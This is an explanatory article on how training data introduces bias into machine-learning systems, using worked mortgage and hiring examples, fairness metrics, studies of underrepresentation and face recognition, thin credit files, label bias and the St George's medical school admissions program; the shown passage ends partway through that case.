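# Sources of bias in training data: how data is collected and which goals it records

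## How systems learn from data, and the claim that bias starts there

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from recorded examples, called training data, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Lenders use it to score mortgage applications, employers to sort job applicants, and hospitals in diagnosis. Chatbots are made by the same kind of process, with written text as the examples. Because the rule comes from the training data, a lopsided set of examples can produce a lopsided rule. If a bank turned away good applicants from one part of town for thirty years, a system that learns from the bank's files may continue to reject good applicants from that area.

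People disagree about how much of the unfairness of such systems starts in the data. In *Systemic Bias in Data Makes AI a Stereotype Machine*, published in February 2022, the computer scientist and venture investor David Magerman traced this unfairness to how people collected the data and to whether the decisions recorded in it fit the goals of the company or society that uses the system. Judging that claim takes some knowledge of what a system does with its data and what people mean when they call the result biased.

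### How a mortgage model learns

A bank might have files on 1,000 past mortgage customers. Each file holds facts about the customer, such as income, debts, occupation and postcode. The facts that a system may use as input are its features. Each file also holds an answer, such as whether the customer repaid the loan. This is the label, which the system learns to predict. Somebody at the bank chooses both the features and the label. If the bank used the loan officer's decision as the label instead, the system would learn to predict what loan officers do rather than whether customers repay.

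Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, also use a loan system as their running example. They split 1,000 files in a typical way: 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for a final test. The test measures how well the model does on files not used in training. It cannot show whether the labels were right, because the 300 test files came from the same source as the other 700.

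The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns one applicant's features into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts those numbers until the scores are as close as possible to the labels, on average, across all the training files. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, Suresh and Guttag (2019) write this as finding the function f that minimizes the average of J(f(x), y), where x is the features, y is the label and J is the penalty for a wrong answer.

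For example, suppose 100 of the files are identical in every feature, and 80 of these customers repaid (label 1) while 20 did not (label 0). The formula has to give all 100 the same score, s. If the penalty is the squared distance between score and label, the average penalty is 0.8 × (1 − s)² + 0.2 × s². A score of 1 gives an average penalty of 0.20, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.25. The lowest possible is 0.16, at a score of 0.8. So the score with the lowest penalty is the share of such customers who repaid, whatever the reason for that share.

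Now suppose the label is the loan officer's decision, and there are two districts, Hill and Harbour, whose applicants have the same incomes and debts. Officers approved 80% of applicants from Hill and 50% of those from Harbour. If postcode is among the features, the scores with the least error are 0.8 for Hill and 0.5 for Harbour. To turn scores into decisions, the bank picks a threshold and approves applicants who score above it. With a threshold of 0.6, it approves everyone from Hill and no one from Harbour, so the officers' gap of 30 percentage points becomes a gap of 100. Real models use many features, which spreads out the scores and weakens the effect, but the bank's choice of threshold can still make a recorded difference larger or smaller than it was in the files.

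The threshold also determines who bears the mistakes. Suresh and Guttag note that applicants worry about false negatives, meaning refusals of people who deserved the loan. Lenders may care more about false positives, meaning loans to people who do not repay them. Raising the threshold reduces bad loans but increases wrong refusals.

### Two meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is an error that more data of the same kind does not remove. *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a 2025 lecture by Derek Hoiem at the University of Illinois, defines it as the failure of an estimate to settle on the true value even with infinitely many samples. Suppose a bank wants to know the average income in a city and polls the users of its smartphone app. People with low incomes are less likely to own a smartphone, so the estimate comes out too high. Polling ten times as many app users would reduce the random variation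 in the estimate but would not correct this error.

In ordinary speech, bias means treating a group worse without a good reason. Judging whether treatment is biased in this sense requires a norm about how people ought to treat one another, which measurement cannot supply. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a good reason, since lenders, regulators and applicants will often disagree.

A system can be biased in the statistical sense without harming any group in particular. For example, a mortgage model might overstate every applicant's chance of repaying by three points. A statistically unbiased system can also do harm. Suresh and Guttag note that women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and ask whether an image search for "CEO" should return women at that rate. Such a result would be statistically accurate, but it could reinforce a stereotype. Whether that would do harm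 is a judgment, and in their view the people affected should have a part in making it.

*Responsible Data Science*, a set of 2019 course slides by Julia Stoyanovich, reproduces a diagram by the researchers Mitchell, Potash and Barocas that shows three worlds in a row: the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to data. Past injustice separates the first from the second, and unrepresentative samples and measurement errors separate the second from the third. Their example is crime figures, which can be free of statistical bias and still carry societal bias, because crime rates reflect injustice, including injustice in how a society defines crime. Stoyanovich adds that designers may sometimes choose to introduce statistical bias into a system to offset societal bias.

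Sometimes a single fault is a bias in both senses, and collecting more data may not fix it. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues at a hospital. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker trains a model to pick lab technicians from their résumés, using ratings by human assessors as the label, and finds that it seldom picks women. He adds many more women to the data, and nothing changes. More data helped the first model because the records of women's heart attacks were accurate but too few. It didn't help the second because the added ratings were as poor a guide to who was qualified as the original ones.

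Researchers use the word "bias" loosely. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used a program that groups documents by their vocabulary to sort 6,520 articles on AI and bias, published since 2000, into 18 topics. Across these topics, the team found two broad conceptions of bias, one concerning the technical performance of algorithms and the other their social and ethical consequences. Some articles treat bias as a setting to tune rather than as something undesirable. The program analyzed only abstracts, so the result is better evidence of how researchers use the word than of what they believe. Still, it explains why two engineers can agree that "the data is biased" when one wants a better sample and the other wants the data to show a different world.

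### Four ways to compare groups

An accusation of unequal treatment needs numbers, and there are several ways to get them. Suppose the bank receives 100 loan applications each from Group A and Group B, and an all-knowing observer can tell who would repay.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 45 |
| Would repay, refused | 8 | 5 |
| Would not repay, approved | 8 | 5 |
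| Would not repay, refused | 12 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The approval rate is the share of all applicants whom the bank approves. Approval-rate parity, which many papers call demographic parity, means this share is the same in every group. The true positive rate is the share the system marks positive among people whose correct label is positive, here those who would repay. The false positive rate is the share it marks positive among people whose correct label is negative. The false discovery rate is the share of people marked positive whose correct label is negative.

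| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80 of 100 = 80% | 50 of 100 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 72 of 80 = 90% | 45 of 50 = 90% |
| False positive rate | 8 of 20 = 40% | 5 of 50 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | 8 of 80 = 10% | 5 of 50 = 10% |

"Positive" means only the outcome the system is built to find, which may be good or bad for the person. For a borrower, a false positive is a loan that a better-informed bank would have refused. In a court's risk score, a false positive is a person marked as likely to reoffend who would not have done so.

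The bank's lawyers could deny that it is biased against Group B by pointing out that a creditworthy applicant has a 90% chance of approval in either group, and that one approved loan in ten goes bad in either group. A critic could answer that Group B gets far fewer mortgages, and that an applicant who will not repay is four times as likely to be approved in Group A. All of these statements are true, but they support different conclusions because the groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the label is truly positive, which is 80% in Group A and 50% in Group B.

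When base rates differ between groups, closing one gap opens another. To reach an approval rate of 80% in Group B, the bank has to approve 80 people, of whom at most 50 would repay, so at least 30 of the 80 loans (37.5%) would go bad. The bank could instead cut Group A to 50 approvals, but it would then refuse at least 30 people in that group who would have repaid. Abeba Birhane warns in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) entry on algorithmic bias that systems often meet a fairness measure this way, by making the better-off group worse off. Suppose instead that the bank matches Group B's error rates to Group A's, approving 90% of people who would repay and 40% of those who would not. It would then approve 45 people in Group B who would repay and 20 who would not, and 31% of its loans to Group B would fail, against 10% in Group A.

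Choosing among the measures therefore means deciding whose complaint counts, and the answer may differ by use. Suresh and Guttag think that predictions independent of group might make sense in hiring, where the law forbids employers to consider sex or ethnicity, but would be inappropriate in medicine, where both can matter for interpreting a patient's symptoms.

A real bank also has no observer to tell it whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fill in two of the four rows. Even a complete table would not explain the 50% in Group B, because the four measures come out the same whether the records are right or wrong. The figure might reflect generations of low wages and exclusion from good jobs, in which case the table accurately records an unjust situation. Or someone may have recorded repayment wrongly, which would make the table false.

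### Magerman's argument

Magerman wrote his opinion piece as managing partner of the venture capital firm Differential Ventures. He had earlier completed a doctorate at Stanford on using large amounts of data to analyse the grammar of text, then spent his career at the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The article reports no experiment, and it gives no figures for its opening examples, which are banks whose AI systems reject minority applicants and recruiting tools that disfavour them.

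Magerman starts from a dictionary definition of a stereotype as something that conforms to a fixed or general pattern, and writes that learning algorithms are pattern-matching machines that discover patterns in data and apply them to new cases. The mortgage model above fits this description, since its best score was the share found in the files. Reproducing those patterns suits a user who wants to replicate the world that the data represents, but Magerman argues that users often should not want that.

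He then says the "root cause of bias" lies in both "how the data to train those systems is collected" and whether the decision-making in the data represents "the corporate or societal goals of the deployed system". These correspond closely to the two gaps in the diagram of three worlds. Faulty collection separates the data from the world as it is, and a mismatch with goals separates that world from the world as somebody wants it to be.

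Much training data is a by-product of ordinary business, such as past mortgage applications, job applications together with the hiring decisions and how the hires turned out, and records of patients' symptoms and treatments. Where no usable records exist, a team can gather data for the purpose, but its decisions about what to gather may skew the result. Developers can also use a program to generate synthetic data, which consists of made-up examples that resemble the cases they expect and include the answers they want the system to give.

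According to Magerman, people presume in all of these cases that the system should model the world as it is and perpetuate the behaviour in its training data. This presumption fits mortgage files well but synthetic data badly, because developers create synthetic data from their beliefs about the world instead of a record, and include their preferred answers from the start. A synthetic data set can already be deliberately constructed in the way he goes on to recommend.

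His moral premise is that systems should not repeat past wrongs. If lenders refused qualified African American applicants, or if the economy put African Americans at a disadvantage so that they default more often, a system trained on the record will continue the pattern. He adds that it may do so more thoroughly than people did, since an algorithm applies systematically what used to happen case by case. He therefore proposes that builders set targets for how the system should behave and then curate the training data to show those outcomes, for example by filtering mortgage files until minority and other applicants have equal approval rates. This target is approval-rate parity, and he does not discuss the other measures described above.

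The argument is attractive because it implies that people make training data and can change it. But it leaves three questions open, and the remedy depends on each.

He never settles who sets the goal. He says the builder of a mortgage model should skew the data towards "the outcome you want to see", but a paragraph later the aim is to make the world "what we want it to be". The "you" is a company with a product, while "we" appears to mean society at large, which has no say in how the company filters its data.

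The phrase "corporate or societal goals" also doesn't account for conflict between the two. A bank wants few bad loans, while the public may want mortgages spread more evenly. With the counts above, approving 80 people in Group B means at least 30 failed loans. The loss would fall on shareholders, other borrowers through higher interest, taxpayers, or the families who lose their homes. Magerman says that curated data will still yield accurate predictions but gives no argument for this.

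The hardest omission is the distinction between a biased decision and an accurate record of unequal circumstances. His example includes both qualified applicants whom lenders refused and applicants whom an unfair economy left more likely to default. Refusing the qualified applicants was a mistake, so correcting those records makes the data more accurate. When applicants did default, the record is correct, and the injustice lies in how they came to be short of money. Changing that record makes the data a worse guide to who can afford a loan. There may still be good policy reasons to change it, but a lender who cannot tell which kind of record is in the file does not know whether filtering corrects an error or introduces one.

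### Earlier classifications of bias

In 1996, a quarter of a century before Magerman's article appeared, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias, as Birhane recounts in an OECS entry. Preexisting bias is rooted in social institutions and practices, technical bias arises from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. They called a system biased only if it disadvantages people both systematically and unfairly, so neither a regular but harmless error nor a single unfair decision counts as bias. Magerman's article deals with preexisting bias and has little on the other two.

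*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst (2014; published in the *California Law Review* in 2016), distinguishes between data that carries over the prejudice of earlier decision makers, data that reflects biases widespread in society, and useful regularities that turn out to be old patterns of exclusion. The essay focuses on American employment law. In July 2015, Barocas and Selbst summarised the mechanics for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces that law.

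That summary by Barocas and Selbst (2015) in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* follows the steps of building a hiring system. An employer first has to define "good employee" in measurable terms, and reasonable people will disagree about the definition. The computer then learns from examples, which can be flawed in two ways. Earlier assessments may reflect prejudice, as when an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. Or the sample may be skewed because the records include few members of a group. These flaws are nearly the same as Magerman's two roots, and Barocas and Selbst place both in a single step.

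Barocas and Selbst also find problems in the features a model uses. Features that sort most employees well can be too coarse for a minority. For example, employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may reveal little about skill and members of some groups attend famous universities less often. Accurate features can also cause harm. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit, but distance also tracks race where neighbourhoods are segregated, so Evolv dropped it. Barocas and Selbst attribute this kind of harm to models that are "too good", because they predict correctly and reflect a real inequality. They saw no obvious way to decide how closely a relevant fact must track group membership before an employer should stop using it. Magerman's "or" leaves out this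 problem, which they had described seven years before he wrote. They are also more pessimistic than he is about a remedy, since they find that where past intentional discrimination shaped the data, there is frequently no obvious way to adjust the data to remove it.

Suresh and Guttag examined every stage of a system's life and identified seven sources of harm. Magerman's two roots cover at most three of them.

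| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Place in Magerman's account |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data is accurate, and the world it describes leads the model to do harm | Mismatch with goals |
| Representation | The sample contains too few of some people on whom the system will be used | Collection |
| Measurement | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real thing, or a poorer one for some groups | Partly collection, partly goals |
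| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same facts mean different things | None |
| Learning | Choices in training widen the gap in performance between groups | None |
| Evaluation | The test data or the chosen measure hides failures | None |
| Deployment | People use the system for something other than its intended purpose | None |

The 2019 version had already described historical bias as a misalignment between the world as it is and "the values or objectives to be encoded" in a model. This is Magerman's point about goals, stated more generally. The longer list adds failures that can remain even when a system's data is sound. For instance, when engineers remove part of a model so that it costs less to run, the smaller model tends to preserve the most frequent features and do worse on rare ones. A court may set the length of a sentence using a score meant to predict reoffending.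 Suresh and Guttag warn that "not all problems should be blamed on the data", and Birhane's OECS entry lists the idea that data is the only source of bias among the field's persistent myths. Magerman had earlier blamed algorithms too, in *Systemic Bias in Algorithms as well as Data*.

A list of sources of bias helps in choosing a repair, although it does not show how much each source matters, and several can affect the same system. Collecting more records of a group helps when the sample held too few. According to Suresh and Guttag, it will probably do little when the label is a bad stand-in for what it is meant to measure or when the recorded world is itself unjust, because the new records pass through the same process as the old ones.

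## Who is represented in the data

A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the system will be used on. If one mortgage applicant in ten lives in Harbour but only one in a hundred of the bank's files comes from there, the files underrepresent Harbour. Even a group with a proportionate share may have too few examples to learn from. If a group makes up 2% of applicants and 2% of the files, a set of 1,000 files holds only 20 examples of it.

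### Why the average favours large groups

Training minimises the average error across all examples, so a group with more examples has more influence on the result. Suppose a hospital has records of 900 men and 100 women who reported the same symptoms, and 20% of the men and 60% of the women were having a heart attack. A model that is not given the patients' sex has to give everyone the same score. As with the mortgage files, the best single score is the overall share, here 24%. That is 4 percentage points too high for the men and 36 too low for the women.

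With 500 men and 500 women, the best single score would be 40%, which is 20 points off for everybody. Balancing the data spreads the error more evenly but doesn't remove it, because both groups still get the same score. If the hospital adds sex to the features, the model can give the men 20% and the women 60%, and the number of men no longer affects the women's score. If the symptoms had meant the same thing in both sexes, a model trained mostly on men would have worked for women too. So the average favours the large group when the same features mean different things in the two groups and the model either cannot tell the groups apart or is too simple to treat them differently.

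A drawback of telling the groups apart is that the women's score is now based on 100 records instead of 1,000. In experiments for *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) found that including group membership among the features can make a model's error rise more steeply for a group with few examples, probably because the model has so little data from which to learn what is particular to that group.

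### How error falls as examples are added

Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training data:

error in group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

In this formula, n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The σ_g² term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the τ_g² term is the part that examples from any group can reduce. The positive exponents p and q set how quickly each part shrinks. If p is ½, the group needs four times as many examples to halve its own term. The last term, δ_g, is the error that adding more data of the same kind cannot remove. The formula applies only once the group has some minimum number of examples.

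An example shows why there are two shrinking terms. Suppose pay rises with experience at the same rate in two cities, but starting pay differs. A model can learn the rate from workers in both cities, but it can learn the smaller city's starting pay only from workers there.

In an invented example, two groups each have 100 of the 10,000 examples in a training set and an error of 26%, with p and q both ½ and an error floor of 5%. For the first group, σ² is 2 and τ² is 1, so having few examples of its own adds 20 points to the error and having too little data overall adds 1 point. For the second group, σ² is 0.1 and τ² is 20, so having few examples of its own adds 1 point and having too little data overall adds 20.

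| Training data | Error when the group-specific term is large | Error when the group-specific term is near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 10,000 examples | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 examples | 12.3% | 25.3% |
| 100 of 40,000 examples | 25.5% | 16.0% |

Ten times as many examples of the group cut the error by more than half in one case and by less than a percentage point in the other. Where the group-specific term is near zero, the money would be better spent on 30,000 more examples from any group. Both groups start with a high error rate and a small share of the data, so an engineer can't tell from those two figures alone whether to buy more examples of the group or more examples of anybody.

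By the same formula, a builder who cares only about average error should often collect more of a small group than its share of the population. In the column with the large group-specific term, raising the small group from 100 to 1,000 examples means dropping 900 of the majority's 9,900. If the majority has the same σ² of 2, its error rises by about 0.1 of a point, while the small group's falls by nearly 14 points. The difference is so large because each new example lowers a group's error less than the one before, and the majority already has thousands. Rolf and colleagues proved that when σ and the exponents are equal across groups, minimizing average error means giving any group smaller than an equal share of the population at least its population percentage of the examples. With p at ½, a group that makes up 10% of the population should get about 19% of the examples.

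This is consistent with the hospital example, where the records were already fixed and training on them served the men. Here somebody is still deciding whose records to collect, and aiming for a low average error favours the small group.

The formula roughly fits real data. The team split each of five data sets into two groups and trained models on sets of equal size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. For photographs of animals and vehicles, labelled by whether the subject moves by air or by land, each group's error depended almost entirely on that group's own examples. For skin lesions, examples from patients aged 55 and over improved the model's results for younger patients, but examples from younger patients hardly improved its results for older ones. For book reviews, course records and census data, the total number of examples mattered more.

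Overall performance on the skin lesion data worsened sharply once older patients made up less than a fifth of the training data. Across the middle range of group shares, though, overall performance barely changed in any of the five data sets, while the error within each group could change considerably. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy may therefore miss a gap between groups that could be narrowed with almost no loss in overall accuracy.

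Using the formula to plan a collection is harder. Rolf and colleagues drew a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and fitted the formula to it. They then used the formula to choose the mix of genres for a larger set. On average over ten trials, the chosen mix did better for the worse-served genre than equal halves or population shares, without raising overall error. But the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from nearly zero to 82%, depending on which reviews happened to be in the pilot.

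When engineers can't collect more data, they can try reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. If a group makes up 10% of the population but 1% of the data, each of its examples counts ten times. This corrects the proportions, but the information still comes from the same few people, and anything unusual about them also counts ten times. In the experiments, reweighting helped most when a group was very scarce, though less than a better mix of examples would have. It made little difference for the course records and the census data, and it increased error for the book reviews.

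All of this assumes that the labels are equally reliable for every group. More examples will not correct label bias, as the résumé ratings showed.

### Groups that gain nothing from more examples

Fitting the formula requires training many models, and it still does not explain why one group needs its own examples and another does not. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation that engineers could check in advance.

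One study took models already trained on a random sample of chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, or online comments, and trained them further, which is known as fine-tuning. For each attribute, such as a patient's sex, it used eleven fine-tuning sets of the same size, with the share of examples from one subgroup ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. It then measured each resulting model's accuracy on both subgroups.

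Some groups gained nothing from being represented in the fine-tuning data. The X-ray model was as accurate on older patients when fine-tuned without any of them as when fine-tuned on them alone. By contrast, the lesion model, which used photographs from several sources, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning set contained none of them.

The usual guesses did not predict which groups would benefit from more training examples. X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the original training data, yet adding more of them brought no improvement. Performance also hardly improved on some of the groups where a model did worst at the start. An unusual mix of positive and negative labels did not predict improvement either.

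Alloula and colleagues propose an explanation they call the latent separation hypothesis. Before it gives an answer, a neural network turns each image or text into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and the final stage works from that list. If X-rays of men and women with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, what the final stage learns from the men also applies to the women, and more X-rays of women add little. If the lists are very different, the final stage has to learn about each group separately.

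For example, the team coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a model to tell odd from even. Colour does not affect whether a number is odd, and the model represented red and green digits in nearly the same way. Its accuracy on green digits hardly depended on how many were in the fine-tuning set. But a model cannot learn that a 7 is odd from examples of 1s and 3s. The model's representations of digits above 5 and below 5 were about twice as far apart as those of the two colours, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share of the examples fell.

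The team measured separation with total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups with the same label have identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. They proved that if only the final stage is retrained, changing the mix of groups can shift a group's accuracy by at most twice this distance, plus any change in overall accuracy. With a distance of 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, the limit is 4 percentage points. Because this is only an upper limit, wide separation does not guarantee a large effect.

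On the real data, separation and sensitivity to the mix did rise together, including in models the researchers trained from scratch. The evidence that one causes the other is weaker. When the researchers forced a model to represent groups more alike, separation fell by about 13% and sensitivity fell from 0.01 to zero, but 0.01 was already very low.

Image-related attributes, such as the angle of an X-ray, generally separated the examples more than patients' demographics did. Balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race had little effect on two large radiology models, while balancing it by imaging procedure or angle raised their average subgroup accuracy by two or three points. A hospital with a limited budget might do better to collect images from more kinds of equipment than to match the demographics of the population.

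That advice has limits, because the models only made yes-or-no predictions and the groups were coarse. Even if the balance of white and non-white patients doesn't matter, the share of patients from a particular non-white minority might. Alloula and colleagues also warn that firms could use such results as an excuse not to invest in data about marginalised groups.

### What tests of face recognition can show

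The best-known case of underrepresentation concerns faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and classified each face by skin type. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

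Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products without seeing their training data. They found a large gap in performance, and a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data is a plausible cause. According to Rolf and colleagues, companies responded by collecting more data for the groups concerned, which reduced the errors and often raised overall accuracy too. This supports the explanation, but the companies may have changed other things at the same time, so the improvement alone does not show how much the new data contributed.

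Face recognition means determining whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from guessing a person's sex. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2019 that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

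Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold, which is usually the same for everyone. If pairs of different East Asian women get higher scores than pairs of different European women, more of the East Asian pairs will be false positives. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names underrepresentation in the training images as one possible reason for such a shift in scores. False negatives have more to do with the photograph, for example poor lighting of dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very tall person. Adding faces to the training data would not fix these problems.

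More recent results show how much products vary. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples from searches for people who were not in a database of about 350,000. In some, false matches were about 200 times as frequent for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as frequent for West African women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

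NIST warns that such ratios depend partly on who is in the database being searched, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match. Group size can explain only a little here. The database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. East Asian women therefore outnumbered Eastern European women by just over 3 to 1, while group size alone would have given West African women a lower false match rate than Eastern European women.

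Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that demographic gaps persisted in the latest tests of software that compares one photograph with another. For the related task of estimating a person's age, however, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* described shrinking gaps among the newest algorithms.

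Like Buolamwini and Gebru, NIST tests the software without examining its training data. Differences between the tasks may explain why the gaps in face recognition are large, while Alloula and colleagues found small effects of demographic balance. Fluid on an X-ray looks much the same in every patient, but telling two East Asian women apart depends on the ways their faces differ, which software trained mostly on Europeans may never have learned. This explanation is a conjecture, since Alloula and colleagues did not test face matching.

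Matching errors have serious consequences, though the software is seldom the only cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, was held for 11 hours over a carjacking while eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

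Collecting more faces creates other problems. Companies have often taken photographs from the internet without asking, and a drive to find more members of a minority can subject them to more surveillance. Sony took a different approach with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented to this use, were paid, described their own demographic characteristics and can withdraw their images later. The set is meant for testing systems rather than training them, so it can help a company find groups its system handles poorly but can't supply the training data to correct this. It is also much smaller than the NIST database, which suggests that obtaining consent may be expensive at the scale training requires.

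### People who are in the data but poorly described

A dataset can include a person but contain very little information about them for a model to use. Lenders use the term "thin file" for a credit record with few accounts or a short history. The borrower may have repaid everything on time, but the file gives the lender little evidence to judge them by.

Suppose a bank approves applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 85%, and that 80% of a certain group would repay. If the group's files contain nothing that helps predict who will repay, the best score for every member is 80%, and the bank refuses them all. With better files, the bank might see that half of them have a 95% chance and the other half a 65% chance, and it would approve the first half. The group's average is 80% in both cases, so a score can be right on average and still exclude every member who would qualify with better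 data.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this problem in American mortgage lending using the credit records of 50 million anonymous consumers. They judged a credit score by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen applicant who does not default above one who does. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. On this measure, a widely used credit score did 7% worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9% worse for the lowest-earning quarter than for everyone else. They had to infer ethnicity from names and addresses, which adds some error.

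They then tested remedies for underrepresentation. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, 23% of them from minorities, with up to 219 facts about each applicant's credit history. Reweighting the data so that minority and other applicants counted equally left the gap in accuracy almost unchanged, as did training a separate model for each group. The two groups' models relied on similar facts in similar ways, so the majority's data was not obscuring a pattern specific to minority applicants.

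Differences in the credit files themselves explained much more, roughly half of the gap in accuracy. The credit score achieved 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, against 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. It also did worse for people who had defaulted before and for people who had never had a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson are less sure what explains the rest. Minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable earnings, which would make a first default harder to predict from any file. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often lack, did not narrow the gap.

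In a simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for all groups reduced the gaps in approval rates by about half. The simulation leaves out changes in interest rates and treats each group's underlying risk of default as fixed, so the figure estimates how much imprecise scores contribute to the gaps and is not a forecast.

Adding more minority applicants to the training data would mostly have given these models more thin credit files. The models lacked information about each person, and some of that information does not exist yet, because people whom lenders turn away have fewer chances to build a credit record. In an article republished by Stanford's business school, Blattner suggested that lenders could make some loans to people with relatively low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. Borrowers who repaid would add to their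 credit history, and the lender would bear the losses on those who did not.

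## Past human decisions used as the right answer

Even a full credit file can mislead a system trained on it if the label is a clerk's decision about the loan instead of whether the borrower repaid. A bank may still train on decisions because every file contains one, but the system then copies the clerks' mistakes along with their good judgments.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), lists the use of past human decisions as the right answer separately from biased sampling. A group can be fully represented in the training data even if the decisions recorded about its members were wrong.

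### How a gap of 12 points can shut out a whole group

Suppose a bank receives equal numbers of applications from Groups A and B, and all the applicants look the same on paper. In each group, 60% would repay and so deserve approval. The clerks interview everyone and can tell who would repay. In Group A, they approve exactly those applicants. In Group B, they refuse everyone who would not repay, but also one in five of those who would. The recorded approval rate is therefore 60% for Group A and 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% for Group B. This is label bias, which means that the labels, here the clerks' decisions, are wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for one group than for another.

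A model that can tell the groups apart gives everyone in Group A a score of 0.60 and everyone in Group B a score of 0.48. If the bank approves scores above 0.50, it accepts all of Group A and refuses all of Group B. The clerks wrongly refused 12 of every 100 applicants in Group B, but the system wrongly refuses 60.

If the model cannot tell the groups apart, it gives everyone the pooled score of 0.54, and the bank approves everyone. Many of those loans will fail, but equally often in both groups.

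The usual test on held-back files would favour the wrong model, because the clerks decided those files too.

| Model | Agrees with the clerks | Right about who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the groups apart: approves all of A, refuses all of B | 56% | 50% |
| Cannot tell them apart: approves everyone | 54% | 60% |

The bank can see only the first column of figures. By that measure, the model that shuts out Group B is the better one.

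Removing group membership from the features may not prevent this, because the model may use a proxy, which is another feature that correlates with group membership. Suppose nine in ten applicants from Harbour belong to Group B, and nine in ten from Hill belong to Group A. Harbour's recorded approval rate is then 0.9 × 48% + 0.1 × 60% = 49.2%, and Hill's is 58.8%. A model that uses postcodes refuses everyone from Harbour, including the few members of Group A, and approves everyone from Hill.

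With these numbers, the proxy has to be strong. If Group B made up only 80% of Harbour's applicants, the district's rate would be 50.4% and everyone would get a loan. But a model with hundreds of features can combine several weak clues into a strong proxy.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first sorting of applications. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants at this stage and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen wanted to save time and hoped that a program would be more consistent than the assessors, who included him.

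Franglen studied how his colleagues chose applicants and adjusted the program until its choices matched theirs. In 1979 the program and the panel both graded the school's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. It had the same target as a model trained on past decisions, though it was not machine learning in today's sense because Franglen worked out the rules himself. The high agreement showed that the program copied the panel well, but not that the panel had been picking the best future doctors.

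The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out by chance in November 1986, when he walked past an office where an administrator was using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes asking the administrator to change one applicant's sex and ethnicity and nothing else. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. Higher scores were worse, and only the first would get an interview. The 18-point difference fits the later findings of the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated. IEEE Spectrum reports the commission's findings that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score and that being a woman added 3 on average.

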